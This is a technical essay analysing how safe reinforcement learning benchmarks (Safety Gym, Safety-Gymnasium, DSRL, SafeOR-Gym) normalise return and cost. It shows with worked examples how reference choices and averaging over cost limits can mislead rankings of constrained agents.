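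A positive return close to zero satisfies the requirement but magnifies small differences. The ε in the second formula has a similar effect. It prevents division by zero when PPO stays within the limit, but an agent with a cost of 26 would then have a normalised violation of one million.

### What a score of 0.24 leaves open

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms, running each three times in each of the 18 environments. Two of them, PPO and TRPO, ignore cost. Another two are Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. The fifth is CPO, from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which is designed to keep every update within the cost limit.

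| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

PPO-Lagrangian earned 24% of PPO's return on average. PPO's cost was far above the limit, so this percentage does not measure PPO-Lagrangian's share of the return that a safe agent could have earned. Suppose PPO earns 20 in some environment and a safe agent earns 4.8, a normalised return of 0.24. The safe agent has reached 80% of the constrained optimum if the best safe policy earns 6, but only 30% if it earns 16.

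Ray and colleagues do not estimate the constrained optimum for any of the 18 environments. The table gives a rough lower bound but no upper bound. If TRPO-Lagrangian's small violation is just noise, the best safe policies earn at least 33.1% of PPO's return on average, so PPO-Lagrangian fell at least 9 percentage points short of them. Ray and colleagues write that constrained methods can "make progress on, or even solve" several of the Point environments, but without an estimate of the constrained optimum, nobody can tell whether the methods solved an environment or only made progress on it.

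PPO did not reach the unconstrained optimum, since TRPO, which also ignores cost, earned 9.4% more on average (a score of 1.094). PPO's return therefore may not be an upper bound on the constrained optimum. On the Point robot, TRPO averaged 1.436, so in at least one Point environment PPO reached at most 70% of the unconstrained optimum. On Doggo, TRPO averaged only 0.688. If Ray and colleagues had divided by TRPO's returns instead, safe agents would have tended to score lower on Point and higher on Doggo without any change in their behaviour. Ray and colleagues warn that they tuned the algorithms by hand and that the results do not show the best each can do.

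### What the averages hide

Ray and colleagues also give averages over subsets of the environments. The normalised returns vary widely between them.

| Environments | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.24 | 1.094 | 0.331 | 0.784 |
| Point | 0.348 | 1.436 | 0.565 | 1.005 |
| Car | 0.373 | 1.158 | 0.374 | 0.794 |
| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.688 | 0.054 | 0.552 |
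| Level 1 | 0.354 | 1.127 | 0.509 | 0.946 |
| Level 2 | 0.126 | 1.061 | 0.153 | 0.621 |
| Recommended six | 0.38 | 1.211 | 0.565 | 1.021 |

PPO-Lagrangian's 0.24 averages about 0.36 on Point and Car with zero on Doggo. Doggo can walk when trained without a constraint, and the Lagrangian methods earn reward on the simpler robots, but these methods largely failed to train Doggo to walk safely. The zero could also mean that the limit leaves Doggo little reward to earn, though later results make this unlikely for at least one task. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a CPO agent earned 30% of PPO's return on the first constrained Doggo goal task, at half the cost limit.

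The drop from level 1 to level 2 is harder to interpret. Level 2 has many more unsafe objects, so the constrained optimum is probably a smaller share of PPO's return there. TRPO-Lagrangian's fall from 0.509 to 0.153 could reflect this, worse learning, or both.

Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six environments for researchers with little computing power. Four of them use the Point robot, and five are level 1. TRPO-Lagrangian scores 0.565 on this set and 0.331 on all 18 environments, so a percentage from Safety Gym means little unless the reader knows which set it covers.

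The violation column counts any cost within the limit as zero, so an unusually cautious run cannot cancel out a dangerous one. But the average does not show how violations are distributed across runs. PPO-Lagrangian's 0.026 could mean that every run exceeded the limit by 2.6% of PPO's excess, or that one run in 38 exceeded it by as much as PPO and the rest stayed within it.

The return column includes all the reward from unsafe runs. Suppose an algorithm learns policy A in half of its runs on the delivery task and policy B in the other half. Its average normalised return is 0.70, higher than the best safe policy's 0.68, even though none of its safe runs earned more than 0.60. Its average violation is 0.19, but a reader cannot tell from these two averages that all of the extra return came from runs that broke the limit.

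### Ranking feasible agents first

Ray and colleagues say that several ways of ranking agents are reasonable, and they use two rules in their own discussion. The first is that any agent that satisfies the constraint is better than any agent that violates it. The second is that, between two agents that satisfy the constraint after equal training, one *dominates* the other if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other.

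The first rule ranks policy A above policy B, although B has the higher normalised return. It also ranks B below a robot that never moves, and it does not distinguish B from a robot that makes ten short trips at cost 10, since both are infeasible.

The second rule does not always favour the constrained optimum. Suppose one robot followed policy A throughout training and another made two short and eight long trips in every episode. The second robot has a higher return (68 against 60) but also a higher cost rate (0.2 per trip against 0), so neither dominates, even though only the second robot has solved the stated problem perfectly.

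This is hard to reconcile with another argument in the same paper. Ray and colleagues prefer constraints to a general trade-off between several goals because a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. If so, A should get no credit for staying further below the limit. The cost rate is easier to defend as a count of harm done during training, but then the ranking mixes how good the final agent is with how much damage its training did.

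Ray and colleagues apply the same rules to averages, and count the constraint as satisfied if the average violation is within noise of zero. Averaged over all 18 environments, TRPO-Lagrangian has a higher normalised return than PPO-Lagrangian but also a higher cost rate (0.265 against 0.245), so neither dominates. Averaged over the recommended six, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates because it has a higher return and a lower cost rate, but the cost rates are nearly equal (0.322 against 0.323) and each environment had only three runs.

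Under the first rule, exceeding the cost limit even slightly can sharply lower an agent's rank. Suppose the delivery robot makes two short trips in most episodes and a third in one episode out of ten. It earns 68.4 at an expected cost of 2.1, and ranks below a robot that stands still. Results from *Safety-Gymnasium* show the same effect on a task in which the Car robot drives to a series of goals, again with a limit of 25.

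| Method | Return | Cost | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27.49 | 27.28 | No |
| RCPO | 18.49 | 21.45 | Yes |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14.57 | 9.84 | Yes |
| CUP | 6.38 | 15.67 | Yes |

TRPO-Lagrangian comes last because its cost is 9% over the limit, although it earns more than four times as much reward as CUP. Measurement noise could decide such a ranking. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), whose *OmniSafe* software library runs on the same family of tasks, report a cost of 26.80 for TRPO-Lagrangian on this task, with a standard deviation of 5.64 over ten evaluations. Even if the evaluations were independent, the standard error would be about 1.8, as large as the excess over the limit.

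A strict cutoff is hard to avoid if the limit is to work as a limit. Letting extra return make up for a small violation would require designers to choose a penalty that weighs harm against reward, a choice Ray and colleagues wanted to spare them. Reporting the cost with its uncertainty keeps the limit strict and lets readers recognise a near miss.

### Safety-Gymnasium: the same divisor for reward, a new one for cost

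*Safety-Gymnasium* moved the tasks to newer simulation software and added robots, multi-agent tasks, and velocity tasks in which a simulated body earns reward for running but incurs cost above a speed limit. Ji and colleagues tested 16 algorithms on 54 environments. They still divide each return by PPO's, but they divide cost by the cost limit. A normalised cost of up to 1 is therefore within the limit, whatever PPO's cost was. In the delivery example, B's normalised cost is 2.5, which shows the size of the violation more directly than 0.375.

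They also publish the raw returns and costs in an appendix, and these show that PPO can be a poor reference. All the agents in the next table stayed within the cost limit of 25.

| Task | Method | Return | Cost | PPO's return | Share of PPO's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, push a box, level 1 | RCPO | 4.35 | 23.47 | 0.82 | 530% |
| Point, drive in a circle, level 2 | CPO | 85.22 | 21.20 | 54.39 | 157% |
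| Racecar, reach goals, level 1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 13.40 | 19.20 | 11.29 | 119% |
| Ant, push a box, level 1 | FOCOPS | −0.14 | 0.70 | 0.46 | −30% |

In the first row, a safe agent earned more than five times as much as PPO, which was free to ignore safety. The unconstrained optimum is at least 4.35, so PPO reached at most 19% of it. In the last row, the denominator is positive but tiny, so a loss of 0.14 becomes −30%.

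On the circle task, TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and PCPO stayed within the limit, as CPO did, and earned between 146% and 153% of PPO's return. These methods update the policy in a similar way to TRPO. PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, whose updates are similar to PPO's, also stayed within the limit but earned only 76% and 78%. Much of the difference in normalised return on this task therefore seems to come from the underlying learning algorithm, so it is weak evidence of how much return an agent loses by staying within the limit.

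In each row, Ji and colleagues mark the highest return within the limit as "the optimal policy", though it is only the best safe policy among the methods tested.

They also report that PPO-Lagrangian cuts cost by 98% on the velocity tasks and loses only 45% of PPO's reward. It is unclear how much of that loss the speed limit makes unavoidable, but it is probably a large share, because the reward comes from running fast. On the velocity task for Ant, a four-legged body, seven of the eight constrained methods stayed within the limit and earned between 51% and 55% of PPO's return. This agreement is some evidence that the constrained optimum is not far above 55%, although the methods may share a weakness. PPO-Lagrangian earned 54% of PPO's return on that task, but 98% of the best safe return.

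To compare their code with other implementations, Ji and colleagues divide the average normalised return across ten tasks by the average normalised cost. Their version of CPO gets 0.56, from an average return of 0.50 and an average cost of 0.90. CPO broke the cost limit on all four navigation tasks, with normalised costs from 1.10 to 1.75, but its low costs on the six velocity tasks brought the average below 1. The earlier violation formula counts any cost within the limit as zero, so low costs on some tasks could not have offset violations on others.

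Needlessly cautious policies also score higher on this ratio. With returns divided by 100 and costs by 2, the best safe delivery policy scores 0.68/1 = 0.68, while a robot that makes one short and nine long trips scores 0.64/0.5 = 1.28. Policy A has an infinite ratio, as does a robot that makes a single long trip and then stands still.

### OmniSafe and later users

In the *OmniSafe* paper, Ji and colleagues list the raw reward and cost for each task without normalizing them, and give standard deviations. The cost limit is 25. The library's documentation also lists raw results in *Off-Policy Algorithms* and *On-Policy Algorithms*, and the latter includes the raw data and detailed training logs.

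Raw results let readers choose their own reference and see how much the choice changes the percentage. On the HalfCheetah velocity task, OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian agent earned a reward of 2,946 with a cost of 3.4. The same paper lists several returns for unconstrained agents on that task.

| Unconstrained agent | Training steps | Return | PPO-Lagrangian's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 million | 3,507 | 84% |
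| PPO | 10 million | 6,922 | 43% |
| SAC | 1 million | 11,489 | 26% |

SAC is another widely used learning algorithm. The safe agent is the same in every row, but its score falls from 84% to 26% as the unconstrained agent improves. If a paper reported only the percentage, readers would need to know the reference algorithm and its training length to interpret it.

The drawback is that raw returns have no common scale, so readers have to compare the methods task by task.

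Recent work on these tasks also judges reward and cost together. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares cumulative rewards on the goal and button tasks under a cost limit of 25. It reports that two rival methods, PCPO and IPO, earn higher returns but fail to find a policy that meets the limit, and it counts this against them, much as under the feasibility-first rule. *CSPO* (2026) uses OmniSafe to run nine *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks and evaluates final performance within the constraints separately from how quickly an agent recovers after violating them.

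## DSRL: reward on a scale set by recorded runs

The agents in Safety Gym learn by acting, so they cause harm while they learn. *Offline* safe reinforcement learning avoids this by training only on recorded runs. From a fixed set of episodes, which record the state, action, reward and cost of every step, the agent must learn a policy that achieves a high return within the cost limit. After training, researchers run the policy in the simulator to measure its return and cost.

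A collection of recorded runs can also set the scale for reward, with the worst run at 0% and the best at 100%. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used this scale for DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark of 38 tasks with over 75,000 recorded runs. Of these tasks, 21 come from *Safety-Gymnasium*, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym (a similar suite with shorter episodes), and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive.

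To record the runs, Liu and colleagues trained several safe learning algorithms on each task while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit. They pooled the runs and deleted many of those with nearly the same return and cost. The remaining runs range from cautious ones with low returns to dangerous ones with high returns.

### What the best recorded run stands for

The formula has the same form as the one for Atari scores:

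normalised return = (return − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. Liu and colleagues multiply the result by 100 in their definition but report fractions in their tables, so 0.54 in a table means 54%.

DSRL keeps both constants fixed for each task, even when someone trains on only part of the data. The benchmark includes filters that remove some runs to make a task harder, and recalculating the maximum after filtering would change the scale. In the delivery example, suppose the recorded runs range from standing still (return 0) to ten short trips (return 100). If a filter removed every run with more than five short trips, the highest remaining return would be 80, and the score of the best safe policy under a limit of 2 would rise from 0.68 to 0.85 without any change in its behaviour.

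This definition does not exclude runs that broke the cost limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), which introduced the FISOR method, likewise uses the minimum and maximum return in the offline data as its reference points.

With reference returns of 0 and 100, the best feasible delivery policy scores 0.60 at a cost limit of 0, 0.68 at a limit of 2 and 0.80 at a limit of 5. A score of 0.68 is therefore optimal at a limit of 2 but 85% of the constrained optimum at a limit of 5. At a limit of 0, a policy with that score must violate the limit. The *DSRL* code sets the cost limit separately from the stored reference returns, and the formula for return does not include the limit.

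The best recorded run may not reach the unconstrained optimum either, because all the recorded agents were trained under some cost limit. If the loosest limit for the delivery robot had been 8, the best recorded run might earn 92, and the best safe policy under a limit of 2 would score 0.74. On the HalfCheetah velocity task, a method called CDT scores 1.0 with almost no cost, but the speed limit may still reduce the achievable reward. On OmniSafe's version of the task, a safe agent earned only 43% of what a long-trained PPO agent did.

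Luck can raise the maximum further. Liu and colleagues average a policy's return over 20 evaluation episodes, but r_max comes from the best single episode among hundreds or thousands. For example, the robot that makes only short trips in one episode out of five averages 68 but earns 100 in its luckiest episodes, so it would score 0.68 if r_max came from a recording of its own behaviour.

Liu and colleagues also kept a minimum amount of randomness in the recording agents' actions to make the data more varied, which probably had the opposite effect and lowered many returns. This may be one reason some policies beat the best recorded run. BCQ-Lag, another method in the benchmark, scores 1.05 on HalfCheetah and 1.02 on Ant, with costs far over the limit on both. Scores can also fall below zero. CPQ scores −1.01 on Ant, so its return is below that of the worst recorded run by slightly more than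 the gap between the worst and best runs. CPQ still counts as safe there because its cost is zero.

An obvious fix is to take the maximum only over runs within the cost limit, so that the reference changes with the limit. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses this maximum in its theory, which assumes that the dataset's safe runs include one with the highest safe return. It would be a better reference than the overall maximum, but still an approximation, because the limit applies to a policy's average cost, while the filter applies to single runs. For example, the delivery robot that tosses a coin for its third trip earns more reward on average than any single run within its limit.

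### One average over three cost limits

DSRL's second formula divides cost by the limit κ, with a small constant ε to avoid division by zero:

normalised cost = (cost + ε) / (κ + ε)

At ordinary limits ε has little effect, but at a limit of zero, a policy with no cost scores exactly 1, and any violation makes the score very large if ε is small.

Earlier studies usually tested agents at a single cost limit. Liu and colleagues use three to see whether a method can adapt to different safety requirements. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 for the *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two suites. They train and evaluate each method at each limit, average the normalised returns and the normalised costs, and call the method safe on a task if its average cost is below 1.

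That average can hide a violation. Suppose a policy has a cost of 15 whatever the limit is.

| Cost limit | Normalised cost | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | No |
| 20 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 40 | 0.375 | Yes |
| Average | 0.875 | Counted as safe |

For a policy that behaves the same whatever the limit, averaging over limits of 10, 20 and 40 is equivalent to using their harmonic mean, 17.1, as a single limit. For 20, 40 and 80, the equivalent limit is 34.3. In both cases, the policy can exceed the strictest limit by up to 71% and still count as safe.

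This happens in the published results for behaviour cloning on all the data (BC-All), which copies the recorded actions without regard to cost and so learns the same kind of policy at every limit. On PointGoal1, where the Point robot moves to a series of goals, its average normalised cost is 0.95. If its actual cost was the same in all three evaluations, it was about 33, or 63% over the strictest limit of 20. By the same calculation, BC-All exceeded the strictest limit on four of the six *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks where it counts as safe.

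The averaging affects reward too. Under limits of 2, 4 and 8, a delivery robot that always makes three short trips scores 0.72 for return, with the same normalised costs as in the table. A robot that always stays within the strictest limit can score at most 0.68. The first robot gets its extra 0.04 by breaking that limit, yet both robots count as safe on average cost. Reporting the results for each limit, or the highest of the three normalised costs, would show that only the first robot breaks a limit.

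The criterion can also be too strict. A policy that uses its full allowance at every limit averages exactly 1, so it is not below 1, and measurement noise will put its measured average above 1 about half the time. The best policies often use the full allowance, as the delivery robot's do.

### The original results

Liu and colleagues compared seven methods, including those in the table below. BC-Safe copies only the runs that stayed within the limit. CDT is a sequence model that receives a target return and a target cost and predicts the actions that fit them. BCQ-Lag and CPQ estimate the future reward and cost of each action and penalise cost. Each cell gives the average normalised return, then the average normalised cost.

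| Method | *Safety-Gymnasium* (21 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |

Only BC-Safe has an average cost below 1 in all three suites. Liu and colleagues write that its cost stays below 1 on all tasks, but their full table lists seven tasks where it doesn't, including one of the Car robot's circle tasks, where the cost is 3.38. Low costs on other tasks bring the suite average down to 0.75. Low costs at loose limits can likewise offset a violation at a strict one.

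The returns are hard to interpret because safe policies score very differently from task to task. On the HalfCheetah velocity task, CDT is safe and matches the best recorded run. On the first circle task for the Point robot, CDT has the best safe score, 0.59, while an unsafe method scores 0.86. On CarButton2, where the Car robot must press buttons, the only safe method scores −0.01, slightly worse than the worst recorded run. BC-Safe's average of 0.34 on *Safety-Gymnasium* is therefore not 34% of what a safe policy could earn.

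### Newer methods, other limits

Su and colleagues' method, B2R, improves on CDT by dropping every recorded run over the limit and relabeling the rest as if each had started with the full allowance. With a limit of 2, delivery runs with costs of 0, 1 and 2 would all be labeled with a starting allowance of 2, so the model can learn from all of them when a user asks for that limit.

Su and colleagues also average over three limits, and their figures for the older methods match DSRL's, so the two tables use the same scale. On the 21 *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks, B2R averages 0.42 for return and 0.73 for cost, compared with 0.54 and 1.06 for CDT. Su and colleagues report that B2R is safe on 35 of the 38 tasks. On two of the other three, the circle tasks for the Car robot, its average cost is about twice the limit. B2R could still exceed the strictest limit on some of the 35 tasks, because they are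 judged safe on averages over all three limits.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a single, stricter cost limit for each suite, 10 for *Safety-Gymnasium* and 5 for the others, following the FISOR paper. Its method, FOCAL, estimates from the data whether the agent can still avoid all future violations from a given state. If so, training pushes the policy towards more reward, and otherwise towards smaller violations. FOCAL's average cost is below the limit on all 26 tasks tested, which do not include the circle tasks on which B2R failed.

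B2R has a higher average return than FOCAL on the nine *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks that both papers include. Their overall averages on the benchmark, 0.42 for B2R and 0.47 for FOCAL, are in the opposite order because they cover different tasks.

| | B2R | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limits | Three, averaged | 10 |
| Tasks in the published average | 21 | 9 |
| Published average return | 0.42 | 0.47 |
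| Average return on the nine shared tasks | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Average normalised cost on those nine | 0.45 | 0.39 |

This does not show that B2R is better either, since it was run with looser limits, which usually allow more reward. Comparing the methods would require running both at the same limits.

Behaviour cloning shows how much the limit alone can change the results. The cost columns below show costs with the normalisation undone, again assuming that the policy's cost did not vary with the limit.

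| Task | DSRL: return | Normalised cost | Cost | Keswani and colleagues: return | Normalised cost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 11 | 0.35 | 1.54 | 15 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.23 | 1.05 | 36 | 0.22 | 3.30 | 33 |
| Ant velocity | 0.98 | 3.72 | 128 | 0.99 | 12.19 | 122 |
| Swimmer velocity | 0.49 | 4.72 | 162 | 0.38 | 2.98 | 30 |

On CarGoal2, the normalised cost triples although the actual cost is slightly lower. On CarGoal1, the verdict changes from safe to unsafe, and either actual cost, 11 or 15, would be safe under a limit of 20 and unsafe under a limit of 10. On Swimmer, the actual costs differ by a factor of five, so the limit is not the only source of disagreement, and two implementations or training runs of the same simple method can also give very different results.

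*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) follows DSRL in averaging over three limits. Keswani and colleagues tested its method at their own limit and found an average cost of 1.29 on the nine *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks. *FAWAC* (2024) averages over limits of 10, 20 and 40 on the full datasets but uses a single limit of 20 on the "tempting" datasets, which leave out 90% of the runs with a cost of 30 or less.

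*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses a cost limit of 25 and reports actual costs, so readers can apply the other conventions. One variant, which learns from detailed cost labels, has a cost of 31.5 on PointGoal1.

| Convention | Normalised cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10 | 3.15 | Unsafe |
| Limit of 25 | 1.26 | Unsafe |
| Average over 20, 40 and 80 | 0.92 | Safe |

FOCAL also tries to avoid every violation, while the benchmark only limits the average cost. In the delivery example, a method with FOCAL's goal would choose policy A and score 0.60 at every limit, even where the limit allows more. This may explain some of FOCAL's lower returns. On the Swimmer velocity task, it scores 0.13 at zero cost, while the 2024 latent-policy method scores 0.62 at a normalised cost of 0.62, which is also safe.

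The average cost can also be within the limit even if one of the trained agents is unsafe. On CarGoal2, FOCAL's normalised cost averages 0.65 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Because costs cannot be negative, that average and spread are possible only if one agent had a cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the limit, and the other two had costs close to zero.

### An oracle that other methods exceed

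Some papers replace the best recorded run with an "oracle", a trained agent that has better information than its competitors. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) does this in a study of learning safety from people's choices. Simulated users, who have different goals but all prefer safe behaviour, compare pairs of recorded behaviours. The method learns a set of skills from these comparisons and then combines the skills to solve new tasks whose rewards ignore safety.

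Lin and Brown give a random policy a normalised return of 0 and the oracle a return of 1. Their offline oracle is CDT, trained on recorded runs with access to the true safety signal and required to have zero violations. They divide cost by the cost of an agent that ignores safety rather than by a cost limit, so a normalised cost below 1 does not mean a policy is safe. The table gives their results for a circle task and a swimming task.

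| Method | Circle: return | Cost | Swimming: return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.000 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Task-Only, which ignores safety | 1.27 | 1.000 | 2.39 | 1.000 |
| SOPL, which learns from comparisons about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 0.014 |
| Reward combination, with equal weights | 1.09 | 0.000 | 0.83 | 0.000 |
| Safe-VPL (Lin and Brown's method) | 0.90 | 0.000 | 0.88 | 0.001 |
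| Safe-CPL (a variant of it) | 0.91 | 0.000 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

On the swimming task, SOPL earns 34% more reward than the oracle, measured from the reward of random play, at 1.4% of Task-Only's cost. This suggests that the oracle missed the constrained optimum but does not prove it, because the oracle had to avoid all violations and SOPL had a few. If reward rose in proportion to cost between the oracle and Task-Only, SOPL's cost would account for only about 2 of those 34 percentage points. The first few violations could add more reward than later ones, but they would have to add about 17 times the average to explain the whole gap.

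The circle task gives cleaner evidence. Reward combination scores 1.09 there with a cost of 0.000, so it apparently earns more reward than the oracle while satisfying the same constraint. The oracle therefore reached at most 92% of the constrained optimum on that task, on a scale where random play is 0%.

Access to the true safety signal does not guarantee that CDT finds the best policy in the data, let alone the best policy possible. The name "oracle" refers to this access, but readers can easily take it to describe how well the agent performs.

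The choice of which return counts as 1 matters for the study's main claim. Lin and Brown describe their method's task performance as comparable to the oracle's, and its two versions average 0.93 and 0.92 over six environments. If SOPL's return counted as 1 on the swimming task, Safe-VPL's score would fall from 0.88 to 0.66 and Safe-CPL's from 0.99 to 0.74.

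## SafeOR-Gym: what a known optimum settles

Lin and Brown's oracle was a trained agent, so other methods could beat it. For some planning problems, software can calculate the constrained optimum and prove that no safe plan does better. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of nine such problems from operations research, the mathematical study of decisions about schedules, inventory and investments. A revised version published in 2026 compares eight algorithms instead of five.

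| Environment | What the agent plans | Examples of what counts as cost |
|---|---|---|
| RTNEnv | Batches in a chemical plant | Stocks out of bounds, equipment already in use |
| STNEnv | The same, with a choice of machine for each batch | The same |
| UCEnv | Which power generators run, and how hard | Switching a generator too soon, changing output too fast |
| GTEPEnv | Where to build generators and power lines | Too many generators in a region, unmet demand |
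| BlendingEnv | Mixing raw materials into products | Full tanks, blends that miss the specification |
| InvMgmtEnv | Orders along a supply chain | Orders or stocks out of bounds |
| GridStorageEnv | Batteries and generators on a grid | Settings beyond the equipment's limits |
| SchedMaintEnv | Production and maintenance of compressors | Overdue or interrupted maintenance, unmet demand |
| ASUEnv | Hourly output of liquid nitrogen, oxygen and argon | Overfull tanks, unmet daily demand |

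The reward is revenue minus expenses, or just the negative of expenses. Failures that hurt only the business, such as a late delivery, reduce the reward, while breaches of safety or physical limits count as cost. The line between the two is a design choice. For example, unmet demand for electricity reduces the reward in UCEnv but counts as cost in GTEPEnv.

### How a solver finds the optimum

In most of these problems, nothing is random. The starting stocks, future demand and electricity prices are fixed numbers, and every rule of the simulator is an equation or an inequality. A policy therefore amounts to a fixed list of decisions, such as which of five generators run in each of 24 hours. Ramanujam and colleagues give the equations to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which computes the whole list at once. This works even when some decisions are yes-or-no and some equations are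 nonlinear.

Solvers of this type divide the possible plans into groups and calculate an upper bound on the reward in each group. If the bound is no higher than the reward of the best plan found so far, they discard the group. Otherwise, they divide it further. When no groups are left, the best plan found is optimal. The solver has then proved that no higher reward is achievable, which can't be concluded from the reward a trained agent reaches.

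The next table compares the optimum with some of the best agents in four environments. The gap is the agent's shortfall divided by the absolute value of the optimum. Rewards and costs are averages over ten evaluation episodes. The OnCRPO algorithm increases reward while the constraints hold and reduces cost when they don't.

| Environment | Optimal reward | Agent | Reward | Cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
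| SchedMaintEnv | −1,221.85 | TRPO-Lagrangian | −1,272.61 | 19.85 | 4% |
| UCEnv | −197,258 | TRPO-Lagrangian | −218,334 | 9.19 | 11% |
| UCEnv | −197,258 | FOCOPS | −220,312 | 0 | 12% |
| InvMgmtEnv | 11,265.97 | OnCRPO | 7,598.66 | 0 | 33% |
| RTNEnv | 363.78 | TRPO-Lagrangian | −12.16 | 71 | 103% |

OnCRPO would score 100% in InvMgmtEnv if reward were reported relative to the best method in the comparison, but it earned a third less than the optimum. Most of that missing reward was achievable with a much simpler policy. Ramanujam and colleagues tested a classical rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a set level, and it earned 10,948.9, which is 2.8% below the optimum and 44% more than OnCRPO. They report no constraint cost for this rule, so the comparison assumes that it also respected the constraints.

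The blending task is more extreme. Its optimum is 1,800, but no agent with a cost below 1,000 earned a reward above 0.04. During training, CPO, OnCRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian learned to keep stocks within bounds but increasingly broke the rule against filling and emptying a blender at the same time. Without the optimum, a reader could not tell whether the agents missed a much larger safe reward or the task offers almost none.

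### Reasonable optimality

Ramanujam and colleagues say that an agent solves an environment to "reasonable optimality" if its reward is within 35% of the optimum and its violation is below 25. CPO meets the violation condition in four of the eight environments in their main comparison, but it meets both conditions in only two, UCEnv and a random version of SchedMaintEnv. Its reward gap is 20% in UCEnv and about 1.5% in SchedMaintEnv, if the optimum of the fixed version is used as the reference for the random one. In InvMgmtEnv, CPO has no violations, but its gap of 35.2% is just over the limit. OnCRPO earns 4% more than CPO there and passes.

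A cost of 25 also means different things in different environments. In Safety Gym, it meant that the agent behaved unsafely in 25 of 1,000 steps. In RTNEnv, the cost adds up the number of stocks out of bounds and the difference between the batch sizes the agent requested and those the plant could process. In SchedMaintEnv, the cost is a sum of penalties, including one that grows with unmet demand, and the designers chose a weight for each. If they had made every weight 30% larger, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost would be 25.8 instead of 19.85, and it would fail the test with the same behavior.

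A more basic difficulty is that the solver must obey every constraint strictly, while an agent can pass with a violation of almost 25. In the delivery example, a solver that tolerated no cost would report an optimum of 60. A robot allowed a cost of 2 can earn 68, or 113% of that optimum. A weaker robot that makes two short trips and six long ones, and stands still twice, earns 56 at cost 2. That is 7% below the strict optimum but 18% below the best return available at the same cost. The test therefore understates the gap for agents that use the tolerance. Rerunning the solver with a violation of up to 25 allowed would provide a matching reference.

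Agents with larger violations can earn rewards above the optimum. In SchedMaintEnv, P3O, which adds a growing penalty for cost to PPO, earned −1,187.52 at a cost of 752. SAC-Lagrangian earned −274.46 at a cost of 11,461, and its expenses were less than a quarter of the optimal plan's. It had some of the highest rates of unmet demand, and a plant saves electricity when it does not produce. In GTEPEnv, DDPG-Lagrangian earned −19 against an optimum of −267.7, at a cost of 689,140. Rewards above the optimum prove violations, as policy B's 118% did.

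The UCEnv simulator corrects requests that would switch a generator too soon or change its output too fast, but still counts them towards the agent's cost. A small cost, such as TRPO-Lagrangian's 9.19, may therefore come from a schedule that was feasible after correction. The cost would then measure how much the agent relied on the simulator's corrections, which matters if the real power station has no such safeguard.

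### Percentages of an expense

Most of the optimal rewards in the benchmark are negative because they represent expenses, so the zero point depends on which expenses the designer includes. A result of −130 is 30% off an optimum of −100. If the designer also counts an unavoidable expense of 900, the two rewards become −1,030 and −1,000, and the same result is 3% off.

UCEnv shows how much this can matter. FOCOPS and P3O both had a cost of zero there, with rewards of −220,312 and −556,101. The first row of the table uses these published rewards. The second shows the results if the designer also charged every plan 830,000 for staff and buildings. The third leaves out 150,000 of the published expenses, on the assumption that this amount is the same for every plan.

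| Expenses included | Optimum | Gap of FOCOPS | Gap of P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | −197,258 | 12% | 182% |
| Plus 830,000 | −1,027,258 | 2% | 34.9% |
| Minus 150,000 | −47,258 | 49% | 759% |

With the extra charge, P3O passes the 35% test although its electricity costs nearly three times as much as it needs to. With the smaller account, FOCOPS fails the test. The percentage depends on the zero point even though the optimum is known exactly in all three rows. The shortfall in money is 23,054 for FOCOPS and 358,843 for P3O in every row. Where the reward is money, the shortfall is easier to interpret than the percentage.

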